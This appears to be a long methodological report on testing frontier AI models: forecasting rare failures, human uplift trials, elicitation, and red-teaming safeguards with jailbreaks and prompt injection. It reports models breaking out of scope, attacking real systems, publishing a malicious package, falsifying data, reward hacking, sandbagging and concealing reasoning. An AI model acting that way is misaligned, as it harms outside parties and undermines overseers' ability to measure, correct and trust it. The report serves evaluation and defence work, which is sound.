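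To extend the pattern, they convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that the highest scores often follow a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores. To forecast the worst of n prompts, they set S(ψ) to 1/n and solve for ψ.

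In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent of the worst probability by the same proportion. Suppose a test produces no failures, but the riskiest of 100 prompts has a failure chance of 10^−6 and the riskiest of 1,000 has a chance of 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts is 10^−2.67, or about 0.2%, and for the riskiest of 100,000 it is 10^−1.78, or about 1.7%.

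Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the numbers of prompts they tried, the method underestimated the risk in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler curve fitted to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a developer falsely confident.

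A low failure rate on the worst prompt isn't enough for safety, because small chances add up across prompts as they do across repeated attempts. If a million prompts each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%.

For a typical-user claim, the method's main limitation is its assumption that the test prompts and the later prompts are of the same kind. Jones and colleagues had a helpful-only model write their misuse prompts, so those forecasts describe a fixed population of people asking for dangerous instructions. A developer would have to start from ordinary traffic and repeat the forecast as people found new uses for the model. The models tested were from the Claude 3 and 3.5 families, which are now well out of date. The forecasts reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, and going from 10,000 prompts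 to 100 million would require four.

Finding realistic examples of a rare failure is a related problem. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for generating transcripts that show a chosen behavior and that the model might plausibly have produced by itself. No training method from earlier work beat the simple baseline of running the model until the behavior appears and then fine-tuning the model on those cases. But the baseline needs a few examples to start with, and finding them takes a lot of compute when the behavior is rare.

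### Trials with real people

Replayed conversations show what a model writes, but someone who wants to misuse it still has to understand the answer and carry it out. A trial with people can measure whether they are able to do so. The laboratory trial mentioned in the previous section is the largest public one for biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The people who judged the samples didn't know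 which group had produced them.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, especially growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. People in the AI group also tended to get further in the tasks they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI access multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

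The trial's finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence of safety. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4% on the core tasks, but hardly anyone finished them. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that trials like this should reverse the usual priorities of behavioral science, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. They recommend enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter. If the trial finds no effect, they recommend an equivalence test, in which researchers set a range of tolerable effects in advance and claim safety only if the data rule out effects outside it. Their example of a worrying effect is a fivefold increase in what people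 can do. By that measure, the biology trial is fairly reassuring about mid-2025 models, since the upper end of its pooled interval is 2.62. But the researchers added the pooled analysis after the trial, and it can't rule out a twofold effect.

The trial only partly meets the typical-user standard. The participants had ordinary skill with AI. They had four hours of training, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But the models ran without their safety classifiers, so participants may have received answers that the public products would block. Participants also had a fully equipped laboratory, which a real novice would have to build. Both differences probably make the trial overstate what an ordinary person could achieve. The models' age has the opposite effect, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result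 as a worst-case estimate.

### What contrived scenarios say about ordinary use

The behaviours that worry people most in propensity tests, such as sabotage or breaking out of a test environment, are usually too rare to find by random sampling. Testers therefore build situations that make these behaviours more likely. They might give the model a goal it can't achieve honestly and leave a forbidden shortcut available.

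For the hardest problems from the hacking benchmark ExploitGym, OpenAI planted a second copy of the answer in a neighbouring service that the model had no permission to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted service in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Apollo Research gave the models a simulated research task about the welfare of AI systems. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 17 of 10,000.

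Results like these prove that the behavior is possible, but people disagree about what the percentages mean outside the test. The rate in ordinary use is roughly the share of sessions in which such a situation arises, multiplied by how often the model misbehaves when it does. A contrived scenario can measure only how often the model misbehaves once the situation has arisen. If a situation like the ExploitGym one arose in one session in ten million, a rate of 55.4% would mean about six attacks in 100 million sessions. If it arose in one session in 10,000, there would be about 5,500.

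There is reason to doubt failure rates from scenarios designed to provoke failures. OpenAI repeatedly revised one scenario to provoke unwanted contact between AI agents, and GPT-5.6 Sol ended up following improper instructions from a message board in 52% of samples. A scenario that testers keep because it produces failures has the same selection problem as a set of hard prompts. Small changes in wording can also change the rate substantially. When UK AISI gave GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking exercises that didn't mention whether the internet was off limits, the model took out-of-scope actions in 60 of 499 runs. With a more explicit ban, it did so in 2 of 500, so neither figure should be treated as Astra's general rate of out-of-scope actions.

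The reply to the skeptics is that real use is vast and includes many strange situations. At 100 million sessions a day, something that arises once in a million sessions arises 100 times a day. Milder versions of the same behavior also turn up in ordinary work. When OpenAI replayed its employees' coding tasks, its monitor flagged serious overreach by GPT-6 Astra in 34 of the 54,218 tasks (0.063%) and by GPT-5.6 Sol in 73 (0.135%). In one of these, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, a task no tester had designed as a temptation. Astra found a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages without asking.

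Both sides are partly right, and the replayed tasks suggest a way to combine their approaches. Contrived scenarios are good for discovering what kinds of misbehaviour to look for, and a sample of real traffic can then show how common each kind is. Comparing two models' scores on the same scenario is also informative if both models are equally likely to treat it as real.

### When a model suspects a test

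Contrived tests often don't show how a model behaves in ordinary use, because they are easy to recognize as tests. Williams and colleagues measured whether GPT-5.2 recognized tests in three ways. A separate copy of the model read each conversation and judged whether it was a test. Monitors also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for metagaming, which means reasoning about how its work will be graded or overseen.

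| Measure | Real traffic | Replayed traffic | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy says it is a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Metagaming in the reasoning | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.87% | 76.03% |

The first row shows that the model can recognize these tests almost perfectly when asked. The other rows show how often it mentions being tested without being asked, which is a lower bound on how often it suspects a test. OpenAI says that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests. Such a test may show how a model behaves under inspection, but a claim about typical users concerns its behaviour in ordinary use.

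Replayed traffic looks much better in the table, but its advantage has shrunk with newer models. In the replayed coding tasks, OpenAI found signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of GPT-6 Astra's runs and 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. After the company removed every task in which either model had voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is some evidence that suspicion didn't produce the improvement, but it is weakened by OpenAI's finding that Astra has more control over what its written reasoning reveals.

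Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse, if it acts carelessly because it thinks nothing is real. This may have happened in UK AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. The model often considered in its reasoning that the hacking exercises might be simulated, and it sometimes spotted real flaws in the simulation. The institute couldn't yet tell how much this had influenced the model's actions. If Astra attacks outside targets only when it correctly concludes that they are fake, the tests are much weaker evidence of what it would do in the real world.

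### Four incidents on real systems

That defense assumes that models can tell when they are in a simulation. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. As is usual for such tests, the models ran without the hacking safeguards included in the released products.

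In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described all this as a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted that explanation and called the first three incidents closer to operational failures. By September, it had concluded that it shouldn't have based such strong claims about the model's beliefs on what the model wrote.

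When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that judgement in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions. The researchers also reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, with stronger signs that the internet was real. It acknowledged that possibility in 88% of reruns instead of 11%, yet went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned that route only when a message stated outright that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning combined with recklessness.

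The other incidents don't all have the same explanation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was within the exercise's scope. In reruns, adding a notice that access was not permitted reduced the share of runs in which it acted against the company from about 69% to 23%. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated and tried several times to give up on the task.

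Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise in which the only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Across 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. These figures have the usual weaknesses of a contrived scenario, since an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior and Anthropic doesn't know how often similar conditions arise in deployment. The newer models acted harmfully only when they said, correctly this time, that the environment was fake.

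Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, because users aren't normally telling the model to carry out a cyberattack. It also says the hacking filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. That seems reasonable for attacks like the one on PyPI, but less convincing for the underlying habit of pushing past limits to finish a task. In simulated software work with no hacking involved, Mythos 5 tried to get past the limits of its environment in about 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Those tasks could not be completed within the limits, so the rate in real use depends on how often users' tasks are like that. A developer could estimate this from a random sample of its own coding traffic.

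## Testing the most a model can do

Someone who wants to claim that a model can't do something dangerous first has to try hard to make the model do it. Ordinary traffic provides little evidence, because few users are trying to get the model to do it. In a best-effort test, the tester takes the version of the model that refuses least, gives it tools and a good harness, studies its failures on practice tasks, and fixes as many as possible. The tester then runs the model on tasks that weren't used in this preparation.

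Most of the procedure comes from METR's 2024 guidelines. METR wanted a score that reflects what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, without the tester having to do all that work. It called its advice "reasoned guesses" because it had not yet run a full test this way or confirmed by experiment that the types of failure it described behave as it said. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page it keeps up to date, still describes much the same sequence. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science left AI agents out of its July 2026 guidance and refers people who test them to METR's companion protocol, among other sources.

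### Setting up the model

METR treats an ethical refusal as a failure unrelated to ability, because a little fine-tuning would probably remove it. Developers can make this fine-tuning unnecessary by giving testers a version that rarely refuses. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a version close to the released one and another with fewer refusals on hacking tasks. The American experts used the first version and turned to the second when the first refused.

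Without a version of the model that doesn't refuse, testers can only place its true score within a range. If a model solves 40 of 100 tasks, fails 40 and refuses 20, its true score could be anything from 40% to 60%. Testers who report 40% are assuming that the model would have failed every task it refused. METR allows testers to count refused runs as successes. This gives 60%, which is the safer figure for a claim that the model lacks an ability.

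The tester should also check that the model is running properly. The international network warns that a provider may serve a model with compressed weights, a shorter context or a badly formatted prompt template, any of which can change its behavior without producing an error. It recommends running a few items first and comparing the results with published scores. The tester should investigate any large gap before tuning prompts.

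The tester next has to choose the model's tools. METR's minimum is space to reason in writing, a command line whose output the model can see, and some way to handle tasks too long for the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). The tester also has to decide what information to supply. OpenAI ran CVE-Bench, a set of known flaws in real web applications, without showing GPT-5.5 the source code or describing the flaw. That matches an attack on a website whose source code is private, but it could understate what the model can do against open-source software, where anyone can read the code.

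The harness can matter more than any single tool. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better in simulated network attacks when the harness used compaction, which condenses a long interaction while keeping the information still needed for the task. A tester whose harness lacked compaction would have underestimated the model. OpenAI also cites CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce published research. Switching the harness to Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code changed the scores and the costs on that benchmark.

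The largest recent effect appears in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The benchmark puts a model into unfamiliar, game-like environments whose rules it has to work out. With ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% for $26,000. With a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests and compacted long conversations, it scored 99.9% for $19,000, so a bigger budget doesn't explain the gap. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test anything dangerous, but a hacking test that requires a model to remember what it has learned over hundreds of steps could underestimate the model in the same way.

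No harness is best for every model, so METR tries several on its practice tasks and keeps the one that suits the model. As a minimum, OpenAI asks outside testers to run its models once through Codex, its coding agent, because real users are likely to have access to it. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists more ambitious techniques, such as generating several answers and choosing the best, or having several copies of a model criticize one another's work. The institute cites research suggesting that elicitation can improve performance as much as training with five to twenty times the compute.

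### Sorting the failures

Once the setup works, the tester runs the practice tasks and reviews the failed runs. METR sorts the causes of failure into three types.

| Type of failure | Example | On practice tasks | On the final tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious: unrelated to ability, with a cheap fix that works almost everywhere | The harness cuts off part of the instructions | Fix it | Fix it and rerun, patch it and let the run continue, or count the run as a success |
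| Real: no obvious fix | The model reasons wrongly about a tricky technical concept | Make a good-faith attempt to fix it through training or a better harness | Leave it as a failure |
| Trade-off: easy to fix on one task, but the fix may hurt on others | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Look for a fix that isn't tailored to these tasks | Leave it as a failure, or fix it if the tester decided beforehand to treat it as spurious |

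The final column is stricter for real failures because the tester could otherwise end up doing the task for the model. An attacker would notice and repair a truncated prompt within minutes, so a score that includes such failures is too low. But if a tester corrects the model's misunderstanding of memory management halfway through an exploit, the score partly reflects the tester's expertise.

Many failures are harder to classify. For bad habits, METR asks whether an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct the mistake, and whether the mistakes mostly go in the same direction. If a model always assumes that tasks are easier than they are, one line in the prompt may correct this. If it misjudges difficulty in both directions, it is probably bad at judging difficulty, which is a real failure. Similarly, testers can put today's date or the instructions for a tool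 into every prompt, so failures from not knowing them are spurious, but the model has to supply any fact that matters to only one task. When a browsing tool garbles a single website, METR counts that as a trade-off even though it looks like a bug, because code written for one site won't help with the next.

A developer could use this discretion to bias the result, for example by calling an inconvenient success a malfunction and rerunning it. METR therefore says that excluding or repeating runs should not lower the overall score, and it treats a significant drop as evidence of gaming. It also wants a written explanation for every final run that scored below full marks, so that an outsider can check the explanations against the transcripts.

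Some patterns of results should make a tester suspicious even if the explanation for each failure sounds plausible. Success should approach 100% as tasks get easier, so failures on easy tasks suggest a problem with the setup. Widely varying scores on repeated runs of one task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, may mean that the instructions are ambiguous or the software sometimes crashes.

The AISI protocol treats this tuning as an experiment. Researchers measure a baseline score before changing anything, run a small pilot study, and keep data from the final test out of the tuning. They also report techniques that didn't help, which saves colleagues from repeating them and shows outside readers how hard the team searched.

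### Why the final tasks have to be new

Tuning creates a statistical problem even if everyone is honest. Suppose a tester tries 20 versions of a prompt that are all equally good, and with any of them the model would solve 30% of tasks in the long run. The tester scores each version independently on 50 items. The standard error of one score is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 50) ≈ 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points.

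If the scores are roughly normal, the highest of 20 independent scores will on average be about 1.87 standard errors above the mean. The top-scoring version should therefore score around 30 + 1.87 × 6.5 ≈ 42%, even though it is no better than the other 19. The chance that at least one version reaches 40% is about 83%.

With the winning prompt, the model would again solve about 30% of new items on average. The inflated score can do harm in a safety test even though it errs toward overstating the danger. A tester who sees the score rise from 30% to 42% will believe that the prompt work has succeeded and may stop there, though no prompt has yet drawn out any more ability. The 42% also isn't a valid lower bound on the model's ability, because the model can't reliably do that well.

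The same bias arises when testers choose among harnesses or fine-tuned versions. It is smaller if they score every version on the same items, since a set that happens to be easy then helps all of them. Fine-tuning adds a worse problem, because the model may memorize answers. METR says developers should not train a model on solutions to the test tasks. In the earlier invented example, where a team raised a model's success at exploiting flaws from 8% to 62%, the second figure would mean little if the team had trained the model on the same flaws it used for the reported score.

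To prevent this, the international network recommends splitting the items into three sets with no overlap:

- An exploratory set of perhaps 2 to 5 items, for trying things by hand and reading the model's answers closely.
- A tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, for comparing prompts, settings and other choices.
- An evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which the testers don't look at until tuning is over and which alone supplies the reported score.

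An evaluator might split a 200-item benchmark into 4 items for exploration, 147 for tuning and 49 for evaluation. The split protects against bias, but a score from 49 items is noisy. If the true rate is 30%, the score will usually land somewhere between 17% and 43%. Running each item several times removes some of the noise, but not the part that comes from having so few items.

The network says its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set usually matters more. With 5,000 items, 1,000 would probably be plenty for tuning, leaving 4,000 to measure a 30% success rate to within about 1.4 points. A larger tuning set also reduces the selection bias. If the tester in the example had scored each of the 20 prompts on 500 items instead of 50, the best score would have averaged about 34%.

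Agent tests are usually much smaller because each task takes a long time to build and run. METR tunes on a small development set, then runs every task in a larger test set six independent times, for about 1,000 runs. In theory this takes a day, but broken infrastructure, faulty tasks and reviewing suspicious runs stretch it to at least one or two weeks.

METR's companion protocol covers cases where the answer is still unclear. Suppose a developer's safety claim requires 95% confidence that a model is below some threshold, but the 95% interval includes the threshold. The developer can rerun all the tasks until the interval falls below the threshold, applying a statistical correction for having chosen when to stop. Otherwise, the developer must treat the model as above the threshold.

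### Successes that came from cheating

New tasks don't help if the model finds a way to score without doing them. METR's time horizon estimates are especially vulnerable to this. METR fits a curve to a model's results on tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a human expert needs. The time horizon is the length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. Relatively few of the tasks are very long, so a handful of false successes on those can change the estimate a lot.

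Reward hacking accounted for more than half of GPT-5.4's apparent time horizon, which fell from about 13 hours to 6 once METR corrected for it. Its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, cheated so often that the correction became the main source of uncertainty. METR (2026) reports that in one task the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to get information about the tests that would grade its work, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its horizon is 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) if cheating counts as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. Excluding the runs with cheating gives 71 hours, but with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because some of the most informative long tasks then have no data. METR considers none of these estimates robust, and its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

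METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure. This is reasonable for comparing models, but it may underestimate the most a model can do. A model that took a shortcut might have been able to finish the task honestly, but the test doesn't show this because the model stopped trying. Extracting hidden source code also takes some hacking skill, which safety testers care about. The best remedy is probably to treat the loophole as a fault in the task, close it and run the task again. The harness's prompts and the exact task instructions also deserve attention, because METR thinks they affect how often models cheat.

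UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked tried to cheat some of the time. More capable models didn't cheat consistently more or less often than weaker ones. In one hacking test that the institute had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's own testing systems, and set off a security alert.

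The models didn't consistently admit to cheating when asked, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often left it out too. AISI uses a second model to scan the records of each run, and its staff read transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result. The automated scan misses some cases, so the rates it finds are minimums.

### Failures that might be deliberate

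Sandbagging has the opposite effect and is more dangerous for a claim that a model can't do something, because it makes the model look safer. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed on tests so that nobody would remove its abilities. Apollo's *Scheming research*, a list of its findings on each model, also reports sandbagging in an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

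GPT-5.5 didn't sandbag when Apollo gave it a reason to fail. It answered every question correctly on two of the tests, with or without that reason. On a third, about its capacity for strategic deception, it scored 99.6% despite an incentive to score below 50%. It was the first OpenAI model in Apollo's testing that didn't sandbag on any of these tasks.

Apollo found that the model's written reasoning showed suspicion in 52% of the deception samples where it had an incentive to fail. In some of these, the model correctly identified the exercise as a sandbagging test. A model that recognizes such a test may answer well for that reason, and might still underperform on a biology test that it took at face value.

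The result is still useful. The model got only 0.4% of the answers wrong, so even if every error fell in the 48% of samples without clear signs of suspicion, it still answered more than 99% of those samples correctly. The remaining doubt is whether the model was suspicious in some of them without writing it down. Forkast reported that Apollo made the same point about the later GPT-5.6 Sol, saying that fewer mentions of testing could mean either that a model is less aware of being tested or that its awareness is harder to see.

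The method depends on written reasoning, which is becoming less trustworthy. OpenAI measures how often models can follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 succeeded 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. Reasoning that shows no sign of deliberate underperformance is therefore better evidence when it comes from GPT-5.5 than from GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI adds that deliberate underperformance is hard to distinguish from a lack of ability when a monitor can see only a model's actions.

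A tester who can't rely on the model's reasoning can still look at its scores. A new model that does worse than its predecessors at basic skills, or fails easy tasks while solving harder ones, needs an explanation. METR also suggests, much as Redwood does for fine-tuning, trying the whole procedure on a "password-locked" model, which is trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Passing this check is weaker evidence about the procedure than failing it, because a model that hides an ability for its own reasons may do so more cleverly than one trained to hide it for a test.

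### When to stop

Elicitation has no natural end, since there is always another prompt to try. METR lets testers stop work on the practice tasks once they have fixed or patched every spurious failure and addressed every other major type of failure. If new types keep appearing, testers need only address the five biggest causes of failure. The choice of five is a judgment call, but a rule like this stops a team from quitting just because it likes the current score.

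METR's broader test is whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the model's performance on the final tasks. Testers have to declare that they know of no easy way to make the model dramatically better. By this test, using only ARC Prize's standard harness would be inadequate, because another existing harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9%. This isn't a criticism of ARC Prize, which uses its standard harness to compare models, but 62.7% would be far too low as an estimate of the most that Astra can do.

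Even a team that meets METR's standard has found only a lower bound on what a model can do, and sometimes the results show that the model can do more. For example, GPT-5.5's scores in UK AISI's tests were still rising when the runs reached their token limits.

A developer deciding whether to release the model still needs to estimate how much higher the true figure could be. METR handles this by adding a margin for later improvements before comparing the score with a threshold. Suppose a developer has promised extra protections for any model that can exploit half of a set of unseen flaws. The model scores 38%, with an interval from 31% to 45%, so it seems to be below the threshold. But if better harnesses have been adding about 15 points every six months, the interval six months from now would be 46% to 60%. The developer should either add the protections now or plan to repeat the test well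 before then.

The margin is a forecast and can be wrong. METR proposes checking it afterward by asking another team to beat the original score, and by comparing how later versions of the setup perform with what the first team predicted. A developer that does this for several models will learn how large its margins should have been.

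## Testing safeguards against attack

When a best-effort test finds a dangerous ability, the tester turns the safeguards back on and has someone try to get past them. The result is hard to interpret unless the tester records who attacked and what resources they had.

### Describing the attacker

In the invented example from earlier sections, hired attackers got exploits for 9% of 200 software flaws in 80 hours. The number of hours only partly describes the attack. A tester should settle seven things before the attack begins.

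| Term | Weaker attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Copies attacks from the internet | Invents new attacks professionally |
| Knowledge of the safeguards | Sees only that a request failed | Knows which filter blocked it and what policy the filter enforces |
| Access | An ordinary public account | An account with special permissions, or permission to fine-tune |
| Time | An afternoon | Several months |
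| Money | Enough for one subscription | Enough for staff, many accounts and rented computing |
| Attempts | One per task | Thousands per task |
| Account bans | Loses the account after suspicious requests | Keeps the account whatever happens |

If the safeguards hold, testing with a stronger attacker supports a broader safety claim, because weaker attackers would probably have failed too. If they break, the result is more serious when the attacker was weaker. A novice succeeding in an afternoon on a public account is much worse than an expert team succeeding after months with access to the safety policy.

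An attacker's access can matter as much as their skill. OpenAI gives vetted security workers a more permissive version of GPT-6 Astra, called Daybreak Blue. On a set of defensive tasks that involve writing a demonstration exploit, Astra completed 2.4% with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Someone who steals a vetted user's account, which OpenAI lists as a threat, therefore faces much weaker safeguards. A test run only from public accounts is a poor measure of what that person could do.

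Testers have to consider the number of attempts an attack takes together with the provider's bans. Suppose an attack takes 400 suspicious requests and the provider bans an account after 20 of them. The attacker needs 20 accounts, and if each one requires a verified identity, getting them may be harder than devising the attack. A tester who can't be banned doesn't face this obstacle and will overstate what an outsider could do. OpenAI relies partly on such obstacles for biological weapons. It worries less about a single harmful answer than about repeated, tailored help, which it thinks an attacker would probably need. A test that stops at the first harmful answer can't measure whether bans would have interrupted that help.

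### What counts as getting through

The tester also has to define in advance what counts as a successful attack. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its release, and that Anthropic said this was not a real jailbreak. Arguments like this are hard to settle without an agreed definition.

For Astra, OpenAI first checks whether an attack unlocks behavior that its policies forbid. It then checks whether the model can still do the task, since an attack that leaves the model unable to write an exploit is of little use to a criminal.

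Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that adds up scores on four questions: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could obtain it. One example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak gets the lowest rating today because every scanner already detects the flaw.

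A filter that blocked everything would pass any attack test, so testers also need to try harmless requests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards on, using both harmful and harmless requests. According to OpenAI, the system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had refused 66.2% and allowed 99%, so Astra's stronger protection came with more refusals of harmless requests.

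### What a fixed set of attacks can support

The attack test that takes the least effort replays a fixed collection of known attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the model's release, reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the system card, other AI models wrote the attacks under instructions to beat earlier GPT models, and OpenAI ran them against Astra alone, without the filters and monitors in the released product. Half of the attacks came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to train Astra.

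The card gives a 95% interval of 88.4% to 94.4% for the hacking score. This interval accounts for chance in which prompts were included in the set, but not for attacks developed later.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 refused 11.5% of the high-risk biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% and Astra refused 97.3%. The older models score so low partly because the attackers were targeting them, but a determined attacker would target Astra instead.

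A developer that tests its safeguards only against known attacks can truthfully report that all of them failed, yet miss new ones that work. When OpenAI replayed previously reported hacking jailbreaks against Astra and its safeguards, none produced a qualifying exploit on the benchmark ExploitBench. But when OpenAI searched for new techniques, it found more jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploit development, and it had to add further protections.

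Replaying old attacks is still useful for checking whether an update has brought back a vulnerability and for testing one layer of protection at a time. But the layers' failure rates shouldn't be multiplied together, because the same attacks may get past more than one layer. Suppose 8.5% of attacks get past the model's own refusals and a filter misses 5%. About 0.4% get through both if the two fail independently, but 5% do if every attack that gets past the filter also gets past the model. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals on biology separately from the filters to make such overlap less likely, but only a test of the whole system can show how much remains.

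### Averages that hide the worst attack

The attack success rate is usually an average over attacks, and a real attacker has no reason to use an average one. For several models, OpenAI therefore reported a stricter measure on StrongREJECT, an academic benchmark of common attacks from the research literature. OpenAI calls the measure goodness@0.1 and defines it as the model's safety against the top 10% of jailbreak techniques for each prompt. If s(i, t) is the safety of the answer to harmful request i under attack type t, with 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe, then

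goodness@0.1 = the average over all requests i of [ the average of s(i, t) over the worst tenth of attack types for request i ].

Suppose ten attack types are tried on the same ten harmful requests, and each type works on exactly one request, a different one for each type. Ten of the 100 combinations succeed, so the attack success rate is 10% and average safety is 90%. But every request has one attack type that works, which is a tenth of the types tried, so goodness@0.1 is zero.

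That zero could also mislead. The measure is based on the best attack for each request, chosen with hindsight, while a real attacker would have to find it by trial and error. No attack in the example works on more than one request, so there is nothing close to a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works across many requests. A model with a universal jailbreak could also score zero, and would be much easier to misuse.

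As with any score from a fixed set of attacks, a model can do well on Goodness@0.1 and still fail against an attack outside the set. OpenAI used to test its models by inserting known jailbreaks into the benchmark's harmful requests. Before releasing GPT-5.4, it replaced the benchmark with attackers that adapt.

### Attackers that adapt

An adaptive attacker reads each answer and changes its approach. The current version of OpenAI's test uses automated attackers that do this over several turns of conversation, and the model has to withstand every attempt allowed. OpenAI kept these attackers out of Astra's training and reports that Astra did better against them than earlier models did. This result is better evidence of general robustness than a high score on familiar attacks.

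The number of attempts can change the result a lot. Suppose a tester attacks each of 100 harmful requests ten times, and 10 of the 1,000 attacks succeed. The success rate for a single attempt is 1%. The share of requests with at least one success in ten attempts is 10% if the successes fall on ten different requests, but still 1% if they all fall on the same one.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attack, measured how well Astra, with safeguards enabled, resisted indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads during its work. OpenAI gives an estimated attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts per scenario, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks came from a curated set of 1,810 that Gray Swan had collected earlier in the year, so the test allowed many attempts but included no attacks made for Astra.

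The 8.5% success rate is hard to extrapolate to a more persistent attacker. If every scenario were equally vulnerable and each attempt independent, the rate would reach about 59% within 150 attempts. If instead 8.5% of the scenarios were easy to attack and the rest impossible, it would stay at 8.5%. Testers should therefore publish results for several limits on the number of attempts and, where possible, for each scenario.

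To test Claude Opus 5's safeguards, Anthropic used a helpful-only model as the attacker and limited it to 400 calls to the protected model. The attacker could see when the safeguards had blocked it and could return to an earlier point and try something else. Each task had a concrete goal inside a sealed test environment, and software checked whether the attacker had achieved it. Anthropic reports a very low attack success rate, similar to the rate for Fable 5.

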